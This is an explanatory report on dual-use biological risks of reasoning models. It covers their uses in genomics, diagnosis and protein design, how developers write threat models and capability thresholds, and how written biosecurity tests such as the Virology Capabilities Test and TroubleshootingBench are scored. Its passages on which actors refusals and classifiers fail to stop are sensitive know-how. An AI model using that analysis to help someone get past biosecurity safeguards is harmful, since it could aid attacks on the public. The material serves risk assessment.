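# Dual-use risks of reasoning models in biology and healthcare, and how developers assess them before release

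## What reasoning models are advertised to do in biology and medicine

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. AI developers offer these models to biologists and medical researchers, who use them to interpret genetic data, design proteins and plan experiments. The models are dual-use because much of what helps these researchers could also help someone who wants to cause harm with biology. Developers therefore assess the biological risk of a new model before they release it and publish part of the assessment.

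OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (OpenAI, 2024) suggested that healthcare researchers could use it to annotate cell sequencing data, physicists to generate the complicated formulas needed for quantum optics, and developers in any field to build and run multi-step workflows. Only the first example is specific to biology, but biologists do all three kinds of work.

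### Annotations, formulas and workflows

A sequencing machine reads the order of the chemical letters in DNA, or in RNA, the working copy that a cell makes of a gene when the gene is switched on. A single-cell experiment produces a very large table with a row for every cell, a column for every gene, and in each box a count of the RNA copies detected. The table doesn't show each cell's type, such as neuron or immune cell, so a researcher annotates the data by adding those labels. The researcher groups cells with similar counts, then labels each group by looking up which genes are typical of which cell type. This takes judgement, because groups blur into each other and some apparent cells are really two cells stuck together. With a patient's DNA, annotation means attaching to each variant (a place where the patient differs from a reference genome) what is known about it, including how rare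 it is, whether it alters a protein, and whether anyone has linked it to a disease.

Formulas in quantitative biology let researchers calculate how a process unfolds. For example, if the body clears a drug at a rate proportional to the amount still in the blood, the concentration after *t* hours is C(t) = C₀e^(−kt), where C₀ is the starting concentration and *k* measures how fast the body clears the drug. The half-life is ln 2 / *k*, so a drug with a half-life of six hours falls to a quarter of its starting level after twelve. Two blood samples are enough to estimate *k*, and the formula then gives the concentration at times when no sample was taken. Real problems combine several such equations and the algebra gets long, so a model that can do a physicist's derivations would be useful to a biologist.

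In a multi-step workflow, the output of each step feeds the next. A team looking for a drug might collect the literature on a disease, analyse patient data for genes that seem to matter, choose one to target, plan an experiment and revise the plan when the results come in. A mistake in the patient analysis spoils every later step, so it is important to notice mistakes early.

### How the models work, and what tools add

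OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The model practises its chain of thought, the intermediate text it produces before answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), this training taught the model to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its own mistakes and switch approach when stuck. Its accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each question.

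Training models to reason at first improved their scores less in biology than in physics or chemistry. OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its earlier model without this training, on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions. With one attempt per question, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics, from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, and from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. A plausible reason is that physics questions can often be solved by careful derivation, while biology questions more often require knowing a particular fact.

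Tools and databases give a model access to facts from outside it. The model writes a search query or a short program, a computer runs it, and the result comes back as text, which the model uses to choose its next step. At launch, o1-preview could not browse the web or accept files, and outside developers could not connect it to their own software through function calls. A healthcare researcher would have had trouble giving it a large sequencing table. OpenAI now advises users, in its help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, to leave large files in storage and point the model to them. The model can then choose an analysis, run it on the files and interpret the results without ever loading the table itself.

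An early outside trial gives some idea of what o1-preview could do unaided. Researchers from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons, were meeting colleagues at the University of Michigan on the day the model launched. Almost twenty of them each spent a few days using it on a technical problem from their own field. *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security* (Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2024) reports on 16 of these challenges. The researchers rated 80% of the solutions acceptable or better, and most likened the model to a Master's or PhD student working as an assistant. It fully solved one mathematical problem, about random vectors on spheres, at the first attempt, whereas GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen short even with hints.

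One of the 16 challenges was biological: designing a protein that functions differently depending on its surroundings. o1-preview listed nine categories of sensing component to GPT-4o's four, and produced a table of 50 examples to GPT-4o's 20. The longer lists don't show that the designs were better, and the write-up includes no laboratory results for any of them. Pruet and colleagues acknowledged that the study was not rigorous; participants scored their own projects, on scales developed without survey experts. The study's most useful observation may be a warning from the researcher who tried fusion design that the model's explanations sounded like a professional's, but some were backwards in ways that a non-specialist, or a specialist in a hurry, could miss.

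### From o1 to GPT-Rosalind

On 16 April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) advertises it for gathering evidence, forming hypotheses, planning experiments and analysing data, with an add-on that connects it to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. Only vetted organisations can use the model itself. By November 2026 the latest version was GPT-6 Rosalind Research, and OpenAI had added medicinal chemistry and troubleshooting laboratory work to the advertised uses.

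GPT-Rosalind did well on some of the tests reported at its launch. In one, it had to predict how well RNA sequences would function and then write new ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied unpublished sequences, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. Compared with 57 past scores from human experts, the best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile for prediction and around the 84th for writing sequences. Using the best of ten overstates the model's performance relative to the experts unless they had as many tries. On LABBench2, a public test of eleven kinds of research task, GPT-Rosalind beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six.

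When OpenAI updated GPT-Rosalind later in 2026, it reported results on a harder test, GeneBench, in which a model must carry a realistic genomics analysis from raw data to a conclusion, including quality checks and corrections. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* reports that the updated model got 21.6% of it right, compared with 20.4% for GPT-5.5, the general model available at the time. GPT-Rosalind used 31% fewer tokens (the chunks of text in which models read and write), so it was cheaper to run. The small difference in accuracy also matters for risk, because if the general model already has most of the biological ability, restricting only the specialist model does little to limit access to that ability.

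OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, now has an add-on that can annotate cell sequencing data, the task OpenAI advertised in 2024. A researcher supplies the table from a single-cell experiment, and the system picks quality thresholds, filters out low-quality cells, labels the rest, and records each decision for the researcher to inspect and revise. All Codex users can install the add-on, even those without access to GPT-Rosalind.

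### Diagnoses from old data

The strongest medical evidence comes from a different and older model, o3 Deep Research, which OpenAI built for general research rather than biology. Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and OpenAI used it to reanalyse the cases of 376 patients with suspected genetic disease, which specialists had already analysed without reaching a diagnosis. The study appeared in *NEJM AI* on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI describes it in *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026).

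For each patient, the team compiled an anonymised packet containing the symptoms in standard terms, sometimes a clinician's notes, and a filtered table of genetic variants. The table listed each variant's rarity, its likely effect on the protein and, in most cases, whether the parents also carried it. The team asked the model for the most plausible genetic explanation and the argument for it, and at least two team members then checked each candidate. A finding counted as a diagnosis only after experts had classed the variant as disease-causing or probably disease-causing, a certified laboratory had confirmed it, and the clinical team had told the family.

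The team had first tested the method on solved cases. In both of two runs, it named the right gene and variant for 48 of 51 patients with assorted rare conditions, and gave the right diagnosis for 45 of 57 with neuromuscular disease. Among the unsolved cases, it led to 18 diagnoses (4.8%). Two were among the 200 children who had died suddenly, and 16 were among the other 176 patients (about 9%). Some of the sudden deaths may not have had a single-gene cause.

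The 4.8% gain came from patients whom earlier experts had failed to diagnose, and OpenAI notes that similar studies of heavily reviewed cases also report single-digit gains. However, seven of the 18 diagnoses had already been made elsewhere and had never reached the record that the team was using. That leaves 11 new diagnoses, just under 3% of the cases. In one of the 18, the model went beyond searching and inferred a missing stretch of chromosome that appeared nowhere in the variant table. It based this on a run of poor-quality readings and the child's symptoms, and follow-up sequencing confirmed it.

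The study cannot measure uplift, meaning how much better a person does with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet, because no second group of specialists reworked the same files without the model. Such a group might also have found some of the answers, since research published after the first analysis had made them findable. The researchers also did not measure how much time the experts spent on false leads.

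### Proteins that work outside the computer

Genetic diagnosis can rely largely on existing data, but most of biology requires testing ideas in a wet lab, where people do physical experiments on biological material. Doing this successfully also takes tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and rarely write down, such as recognising by eye that a sample has gone wrong.

Models now contribute to laboratory work by proposing experiments that scientists or robots carry out. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes a December 2025 project in which GPT-5 suggested changes to a standard laboratory protocol, scientists carried them out and reported back, and the model revised its suggestions. OpenAI reported a 79-fold gain in efficiency. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) described connecting the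 model to an automated laboratory run with the company Ginkgo Bioworks, where it proposed experiments and used the results to choose what to try next. Scientific American reported that after more than 36,000 tests, the system had cut the cost of making a protein by about 40% compared with a published benchmark.

Designing new proteins is more ambitious. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. The general-purpose models produced their designs by reasoning and writing code. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed very small proteins meant to attach to one of five human proteins, the way many medicines do, and a partner company made and tested them. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) showed evidence of binding. Every target had at least one success, but one target accounted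 for 18 of the 35 and another for only one.

The model relied on specialist programs for part of this work. It proposed the three-dimensional shapes, then one program chose the amino acids that would fold into each shape, and others picked which candidates were worth making. Without such help, the general model is still weak at some basic tasks. When OpenAI's best internal model had to predict a protein's structure from its sequence alone, it averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.93 for a dedicated predictor. Even a protein that binds to its target can do nothing useful there.

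Specialist systems have higher reported hit rates. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a widely used design program. A July 2025 preprint, *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate*, claims 68% for small proteins designed with Chai-2, a newer system. The targets differ between studies, so the percentages allow a rough ranking at best.

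In August 2026, Anthropic, a rival developer, had its model Claude operate the specialist programs instead of replacing them. Vonk (2026), in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*, reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (about 27%) bound, with successes against 14 of the 15 targets that gave a usable measurement. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two companies that tested the designs, judged Claude at least expert-level at running such tools and said that setting up even one of them used to take hours of dealing with software errors. That work was a nuisance for drug researchers, but it was also an unintended barrier to people with less skill.

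### Why developers cannot remove only the harmful part

OpenAI acknowledged from the beginning that chain-of-thought training could bring substantial benefits while also increasing the risks that come with greater intelligence. It wrote this in the *o1 system card*, the document that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. An obvious response is to keep the model's medical capabilities and remove the dangerous ones.

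Beneficial and harmful uses draw on the same knowledge. To judge whether a genetic variant is making a child ill, a model has to know what the variant does to a protein, and knowing how biological changes cause disease is also useful to anyone who wants to cause it. Vaccine developers need to know how viruses enter cells and evade the immune system. Pruet and colleagues encountered this overlap in their protein exercise, where "drug load" refers to whatever a designed protein carries, whether a medicine or a toxin.

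The reasoning is even harder to separate, because spotting an error in an analysis or working out why an experiment failed takes general skills rather than biological knowledge, and a model that lost them would also be worse at tasks outside biology. The results above are consistent with this, since general-purpose models produced the rare-disease leads and the protein shapes, and on GeneBench the general model scored within about a point of the specialist.

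Some material is mainly useful for causing harm, and a developer can try to leave it out of the training data or have the model refuse to discuss it. This is worth doing, but its effect is limited because a model that reasons well and can search the literature depends less on what it memorised. Broad restrictions would also affect many legitimate users. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) counted almost 8.4 million ChatGPT messages a week on advanced science and mathematics, from about 1.3 million people. Some of the researchers who most need detailed knowledge of dangerous diseases are preparing defences against them.

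The overlap also appears in risk tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers abilities relevant to biological misuse in a model that OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026. The model excelled at carrying out protein-design workflows, an ability that drug companies would also want.

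## Stating who could misuse a model and how much help would matter

Before testing a model for biological risk, a developer writes a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what currently stops them and what the AI could change. Test scores mean little without one. For example, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol was skilled at protein design, but this matters for security only if someone who wants to cause harm cannot already design proteins and is held back partly by that inability.

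OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the three categories of danger the company tracks most closely: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A danger must meet five criteria to be on the list. The model's ability must plausibly lead to harm, and the harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be new, meaning that the same people could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools available in about 2021.

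Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for ranking biology high among the risks of general-purpose language models. A virus can spread far beyond the people it first infects, unlike weapons with local effects. Laboratory materials and equipment have also become cheaper and more standardised, which makes them easier to obtain. Anthropic considers the danger improbable but very serious, and acknowledges that its staff disagree about how large it is.

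Expected harm is roughly N × p × S, where N is the number of serious attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and S is the damage if it does. Nobody has good figures for any of these, but a model could raise each one separately. It could raise N by making a project look feasible to people who would otherwise have dropped it, p by helping with steps that people get wrong, and S by enabling something worse than anything that exists. Which increase matters most depends on who is using the model.

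### Novices, trained scientists and states

In most of this debate, a novice is a person with little or no laboratory training, who cannot easily tell good published advice from bad and might not recognise a failed experiment. Novices are numerous, so even a small rise in p could matter if enough of them tried. They also depend most heavily on the model, and would probably have followed the backwards explanations that the fusion researcher caught in the Los Alamos trial.

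A trained scientist already has hands-on skill and perhaps a laboratory, but usually in only one specialism. An ambitious project may need several, so the scientist would have to involve colleagues, any of whom might ask questions or go to the police. A model that supplies the missing expertise reduces that risk. The scientist can also ask the model better questions than a novice could, and check its answers. There are far fewer trained scientists than novices, and very few of them would want to cause harm, but each would start with a much higher chance of success.

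A state programme already has buildings, staff, money and time. A model mostly offers it speed, and perhaps designs its scientists would not have found, so the concern here is more with S. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief published on 31 July 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, groups states with other sophisticated actors. The Forum suggests these actors may be especially interested in systems that coordinate complicated work while making it harder to detect or trace.

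A safeguard that hinders one of these actors may not hinder another. With the most familiar safeguards, the model refuses a request, or a classifier (a separate program that checks requests and answers) blocks the exchange. These hinder a novice, who needs a lot of help and has few other places to get it. A trained scientist needs less help and would ask many of the same questions that honest colleagues ask every week, so rules strict enough to stop that scientist would also stop the colleagues. Developers can limit fuller use of a model to vetted organisations, an arrangement called trusted access, but a scientist who turns to misuse may already work at one.

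None of this does much to stop a state that trains its own model or steals someone else's. To prevent theft, the developer has to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI therefore requires security controls as well as safeguards against misuse once a model crosses its first biological threshold. Guarding the weights does not stop a novice from misusing the model through an ordinary account. A developer's claim that its safeguards are effective is therefore incomplete unless it names the actor they are meant to stop.

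### How each advertised ability could lower a barrier

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between lowering barriers, which lets more people do what some can already do, and raising the ceiling of harm, which lets the most capable people do more. A model can lower barriers just by reducing the expertise that people need to use existing methods. It could therefore increase the risk from novices even if it cannot make original discoveries.

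Much of the relevant expertise goes into running specialist software. A user has to understand the biology, choose the right program, format the data for it, write small scripts, interpret the technical output and pass it on to the next program. An untrained person can get stuck at any of these steps. In 2024, OpenAI advertised o1-preview for annotating data, deriving formulas and building workflows, and these uses cover most of the steps.

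A small hospital may be able to pay for DNA sequencing but not for a specialist to read the results. Much of a model's appeal is that it can explain which findings matter and which are probably noise. For a person with bad intentions, the same help could replace a specialist who would have wondered what the data were for. The Forum concentrates on tools for design and engineering, and leaves many analytic tools, such as those for benign classification or quality control, outside its main concern. Labelling cells is not worrying in itself, but the skill of looking at an unfamiliar result and working out what to do next carries over to misuse.

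Quantitative work raises a similar problem. Any pharmacology textbook gives the formula for a drug's half-life, but an untrained person doesn't know when the formula applies or what to measure. A model can make those judgements and do the algebra. The calculation can rule out options that the person would otherwise have to test, so they need fewer experiments. This matters most to people who are short of time and materials.

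However, biology offers fewer known quantities to calculate from than physics does, and many have to be measured first. A novice who puts in unreliable measurements will get an unreliable answer. A model's mathematical ability is probably more useful to a trained scientist who has good measurements but rusty mathematics.

The Forum puts most weight on joining separate tools into one workflow. Different research groups write biological software, often with little thought for how it will work with other groups' programs. Running even one program can be laborious, as Adaptyv Bio's remark about hours lost to software errors suggests. An AI agent is a model that can plan, remember and use tools with little supervision. It can choose the programs, run them, move results between them and revise the plan when something fails. The Forum cites a June 2026 assessment by RAND, a US research institute,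 in which agents could already handle the early steps of selecting and operating biological tools. The Forum thinks agents may soon coordinate longer workflows, and that laboratories customers can use remotely could extend those workflows into physical work.

A model and a tool together may be able to do things that neither can do alone, so a developer that tests only the model can miss the risk. According to the Forum, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs made evaluation methods for agents a near-term biosecurity priority in July 2026. Agents also complicate the threat model, because most assessments assume that a person asks questions and a model answers them. The Forum expects future agents to carry out parts of the work with limited human involvement, which could make harmful activity harder to notice and interrupt.

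The Forum is concerned that models could help experts by finding patterns in biological data that researchers would miss, and by searching through more designs than a team could examine by hand. To help in this way, a model would have to contribute something new, which the protein designs of 2026 make less hypothetical.

The brief is best read as a list of possibilities. The Forum compiled it from conversations with experts at its member companies and elsewhere, and did not estimate how likely each route is or how much it would add.

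### Hands-on skill, materials and organisation

The main objection to this is that a lack of information is not what stops people. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, and a project also needs materials, equipment, and often several people who will work together in secret for a long time. If these are the real limits, a novice would fail even with a perfect adviser.

A simple calculation shows how much the objection matters. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a person has a 50% chance at each. Their chance of finishing is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If a model raises the chance at every step to 70%, the chance of finishing rises to 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, which is 29 times higher. If the model helps only with the five steps that depend on information, the chance of finishing is about 0.5%, roughly five times higher than without the model. If the person cannot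 complete one step because they cannot get the materials, the chance of finishing is zero however good the model is.

People can also retry a failed step. Someone who gets two attempts at each step has a 75% chance of passing it and about a 5.6% chance of finishing, without any help from a model. But this assumes that the attempts are independent, and a novice who doesn't know what went wrong will often repeat the mistake. Another attempt is therefore mainly useful to someone who can troubleshoot, or find out why the last one failed.

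Anthropic's reply to the objection relies partly on this. The internet is full of contradictory advice, and unlike a web page, a model can respond when someone gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. Anthropic reported in 2025 that within a year Claude had gone from below expert level to comfortably above it on a written test of virology troubleshooting. But in a written test, the model is given a description of the problem. In a laboratory, the person has to notice the problem and describe it correctly, and noticing is a large part of tacit knowledge.

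Tacit knowledge may also matter less than the objection implies. In a 2024 pilot with eight people, Anthropic found no evidence of uplift on basic laboratory tasks, but the participants who had only the internet also did surprisingly well. This evidence is weak and doesn't clearly favour either side, because beginners who can manage without much tacit knowledge may also manage without a model.

It is less clear how long the physical limits will last. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists laboratories, trained staff, specialised equipment and experimental testing among the remaining barriers, and concludes that they "still matter, but they are weakening". It also claims that language models can help users substitute for tacit knowledge that once took decades to acquire. The pilot and the written test do not support a claim that strong. A model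 can put some unwritten knowledge into words, but people don't acquire a manual skill just by reading a description of it.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that AI agents could reduce the organisational work of coordinating tasks and adapting plans, even if the science stays as hard as before. A plot that uses an agent might need fewer people, although the agent cannot make those people reliable or discreet.

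The objection is strongest for novices, who tend to lack skill, materials and an organisation, and much weaker for a trained scientist, who already has the skill and may have the laboratory. This is awkward for developers, who have given much of their attention to novices. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its evaluations focused on whether models could help non-experts, while accepting that this was far from the only scenario.

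### MI5's warning

To build a threat model, developers also need some idea of whether anyone is trying to carry out an attack, but they have limited means of finding out. Anthropic acknowledges that governments know more about the plans and intentions of possible attackers.

On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that his greatest concern about the misuse of AI was terrorists developing biological weapons or creating new pathogens. He warned that AI could "change the stakes" on such weapons, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that he also said what he feared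 had not yet happened. Earlier that year MI5 had opened an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on other agencies and on the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

MI5 has secret intelligence that developers lack, so its ranking of the dangers deserves some weight. But the reported remarks include no estimate of likelihood and no case of terrorists using AI for biology. The closest evidence is a Reuters report that MI5 has caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. Such people evidently turn to AI for help, but it is unclear how much it would help them in biology.

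Developers can rarely tell from their own records whether a user means harm, because someone working on a vaccine could make the same request as someone who does. In September 2026, Anthropic flagged five instances over nine months in which people had used Claude for biological work with potential weapons applications. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic did not claim that those users meant harm.

### The wording of the thresholds

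A developer turns its threat model into a rule by setting a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". Assistance is "counterfactual" if the novice would otherwise have lacked it. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and compares the model's help with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021".

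A model can reach Critical in two ways. It might "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as one that OpenAI considers comparable to the biological agents the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention treats as most serious. Or, if connected to tools and equipment, it could "complete the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" for a new or already regulated biological threat "without human intervention".

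At High, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model outside the company. At Critical, it must stop further development of the model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

Read literally, neither threshold covers a model that gives a trained scientist substantial help with a known threat, since High concerns novices and the expert part of Critical concerns novel threats. OpenAI may be assuming that any such model would also help novices and so reach High anyway. That is plausible for explanations and general advice, but less so for help that only an expert can use, such as a calculation based on good measurements. The definitions also fit states poorly, because OpenAI describes the risk at High as more frequent attacks by non-state actors, and the Critical wording does not distinguish a government's expert from any other.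 McCallum's fear of terrorists creating new pathogens combines the people OpenAI has in mind at High with an outcome it places at Critical.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document repeats the High and Critical definitions as Tiers 2 and 3, adds a lower Tier 1 and gives examples of each. It keeps the same wording about "known" threats but sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

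OpenAI's examples blur the boundary between Tiers 1 and 2 because troubleshooting appears in both. Tier 1, where a model offers little advantage over public information or only minor help to experts, includes troubleshooting common failures and giving step-by-step guidance with specific settings. Tier 2 includes "accurate and successful troubleshooting." The difference must lie in how well the model troubleshoots and for whom, so developers have to measure both.

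Anthropic used a similar threshold in 2025. It applied stronger protections (AI Safety Level 3) to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific or technical backgrounds develop such weapons. It did this as a precaution, without proof that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI has also applied stronger protections when it could not show that a model was below a threshold. The burden of proof matters as much as the definition of the threshold, because two companies with identical thresholds would make different decisions if only one waited for positive evidence.

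OpenAI's wording may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, still used the existing thresholds.

### What counts as meaningful

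OpenAI's criteria require that it be able to measure any danger it tracks, and the High threshold is hard to reconcile with that. OpenAI writes that its tier system for these risks "quantifies model capabilities", but it gives no number for "meaningful", and the only figure in the biological tiers is the year 2021. Nobody can test the outcome directly either, since that would mean letting beginners try to make a weapon.

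Replacing "meaningful" with a multiple, such as threefold uplift, would still leave the baseline and the level of risk unspecified. If 30% of beginners complete a harmless laboratory task with a new model, compared with 3% using a textbook, 10% using a search engine and 25% using last year's model, the uplift is tenfold, threefold or 1.2-fold depending on the comparison. The same multiple can also describe very different increases in risk. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is tenfold, and so is a rise from 5% to 50%. Over 100 attempts, the smaller rise adds 0.09 expected successes and the larger one adds 45.

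OpenAI does at least state a baseline, and because it is fixed, it can reveal gains that build up over several models. If eight models in a row each improved on the last by a factor of 1.3, the total gain would be about eightfold, but a developer that compared each model only with its predecessor might never see a meaningful increase. However, a trial can't recreate the internet of 2021 for its volunteers. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and researchers have published several more years of papers. A comparison group using today's internet will probably do better than one limited to what was available in 2021, so the trial will tend to understate uplift relative to OpenAI's baseline.

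Anthropic compares its models with the internet because that is the easiest alternative for someone to use. If this means today's internet, the comparison shows what a model adds now. OpenAI's threshold uses a different comparison, so a result that looks small by Anthropic's measure could be large by OpenAI's.

The definition of a novice also affects the answer. A mechanical engineer has a basic technical background, but whether it counts as "relevant" is debatable. A biology graduate has a relevant background and would probably start from a higher level. The graduate might gain less from the model in relative terms and still end up more capable than the engineer. A developer could therefore report very different uplift for the same model depending on which group it tested.

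A more practical standard, based on one of OpenAI's examples for Tier 2, is whether a model provides information similar to what a person would get from talking directly to an expert. A developer could test this by giving some beginners a model and others a human expert to consult, then comparing how well the two groups do on a safe task. The test wouldn't show how closely success on the safe task corresponds to the ability to cause harm.

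OpenAI sets scores on individual tests in advance as indicative thresholds. Reaching one is a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. OpenAI says that a high score does not prove this, though some tests can help rule it out. It treats one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since better ways of using the model may bring out abilities that the testers missed. It then makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were.

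There is a reasonable case for leaving room for judgement, because a careful reading of several good tests is better than a precise cut-off on a poor one. But the company making the judgement also wants to release the model. The Belfer Center considers corporate frameworks useful but unstandardised and vulnerable to competitive pressure. For outsiders to check the decision, OpenAI would need to specify the task, who attempts it, what resources the comparison group has and how large a gain counts. Testing cannot determine how large that gain should be, because the answer depends on how much extra risk to accept in return for the model's benefits.

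## Testing knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting

The simplest way to look for signs that a model has crossed a capability threshold is to give it a written test. A developer can put the same few hundred questions to every new model and compare the results with human experts' scores. These tests cannot show what a beginner would achieve in a laboratory with the model's help, but trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers rely heavily on written tests.

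Specialists write the test questions about problems they know from their own work, and other specialists review them. A separate group of experts then takes the test. The developer sets an indicative threshold within the range of the experts' scores, often at the 80th percentile, which only the top fifth of them beat. A model score above the threshold is a sign of risk.

OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, but OpenAI compares the model with experts because a novice usually has no expert to ask, and a model that answers as well as a good expert could provide that help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning to work in a wet lab, especially acquiring tacit knowledge and learning to troubleshoot. All four of OpenAI's tests for the High threshold are therefore about laboratory problems rather than textbook facts.

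A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. A model that cannot find the mistake in a written description of a failed experiment is unlikely to be much help to a beginner whose experiment has failed, provided the testers got the model to perform as well as it can.

### The four tests for OpenAI's High threshold

The virology test for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, consists of 322 questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published them in 2025 as the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that exam-style questions about academic facts miss troubleshooting, a major part of successful laboratory work. Each VCT question describes a detailed laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements.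 The model must select every true statement and no false ones to get credit.

Under this marking, a person who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time would get full credit on only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of questions with five statements. That helps explain why 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 31%, rounded from the 30.8% scored by the expert at the 78th percentile, and Astra exceeded it with 55.78%.

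Astra's score is about two and a half times the experts' average, but the marking exaggerates the difference. If every question had five statements and mistakes were independent, the experts' 22.1% would correspond to judging about 74% of statements correctly and Astra's 55.78% to about 89%, which is still a clear lead for Astra.

The ProtocolQA test has 108 questions. Each takes a common published laboratory procedure, introduces a serious error, describes the result and asks how to fix it. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, wrote the original questions as multiple choice. OpenAI removed the options, so the model has to write a short answer, which is harder and closer to real use. For the baseline, 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of wet-lab experience took the test, and their 80th-percentile score was 54%. Astra scored 41.36%. This is the only one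 of its four results that OpenAI counts as below the threshold.

OpenAI built the tacit knowledge test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. It has 60 four-option multiple-choice questions covering all five stages into which OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat. The tacit knowledge questions are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, so that finding an answer would require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people who work in the field. The troubleshooting questions are meant for people who have tried the procedure themselves. The threshold is 80%, and Astra scored 63.33%.

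For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote 52 procedures that they had personally used. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, 156 in total. For each question, they introduced a realistic mistake and described the failure it caused. Twelve other experts took the test, and the 80th percentile of their scores was 36.4%, compared with Astra's score of 48.44%.

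Some thresholds are harder to meet than others. For the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI took the most common expert answer to each question and marked those answers as if one person had given them, rather than using the 80th percentile of individual experts. A group usually does better than its members because their mistakes partly cancel out. If five experts each have an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority of them will be right about 68% of the time. A model that reaches 80% on this test has therefore matched a panel, which is harder than matching a typical expert.

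Thresholds based on small groups of experts are also unreliable. With 12 people, the 80th percentile depends mostly on how the third- and fourth-best scored. A different dozen scientists might have put the TroubleshootingBench threshold several points higher or lower. Astra's 12-point lead gives some protection against this variation, but a narrower lead would not.

The baseline also helps explain why Astra passed TroubleshootingBench and failed ProtocolQA. Its scores on the two tests differed by only seven points, while the experts' thresholds differed by almost 18. The thresholds may differ this much because experts find it easier to spot a glaring error in a familiar procedure than a subtle one in a colleague's private version. If so, Astra failed ProtocolQA more because the experts did well on it than because the model has a particular weakness.

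OpenAI concluded that three of the four results were above their thresholds and, as a precaution, treated Astra as High. However, the scores given so far put Astra above the threshold on only two tests. The third is the tacit knowledge test, where whether Astra exceeded the threshold depends on how OpenAI counts refusals.

### How refusals change a score

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dual-use requests or answer only the safe part. Ordinary marking counts both responses as wrong, even though the model may know the answer. To avoid underestimating a model, OpenAI also reports a refusal-adjusted score, which counts refused questions as correct and so gives an upper bound on what the model could have scored.

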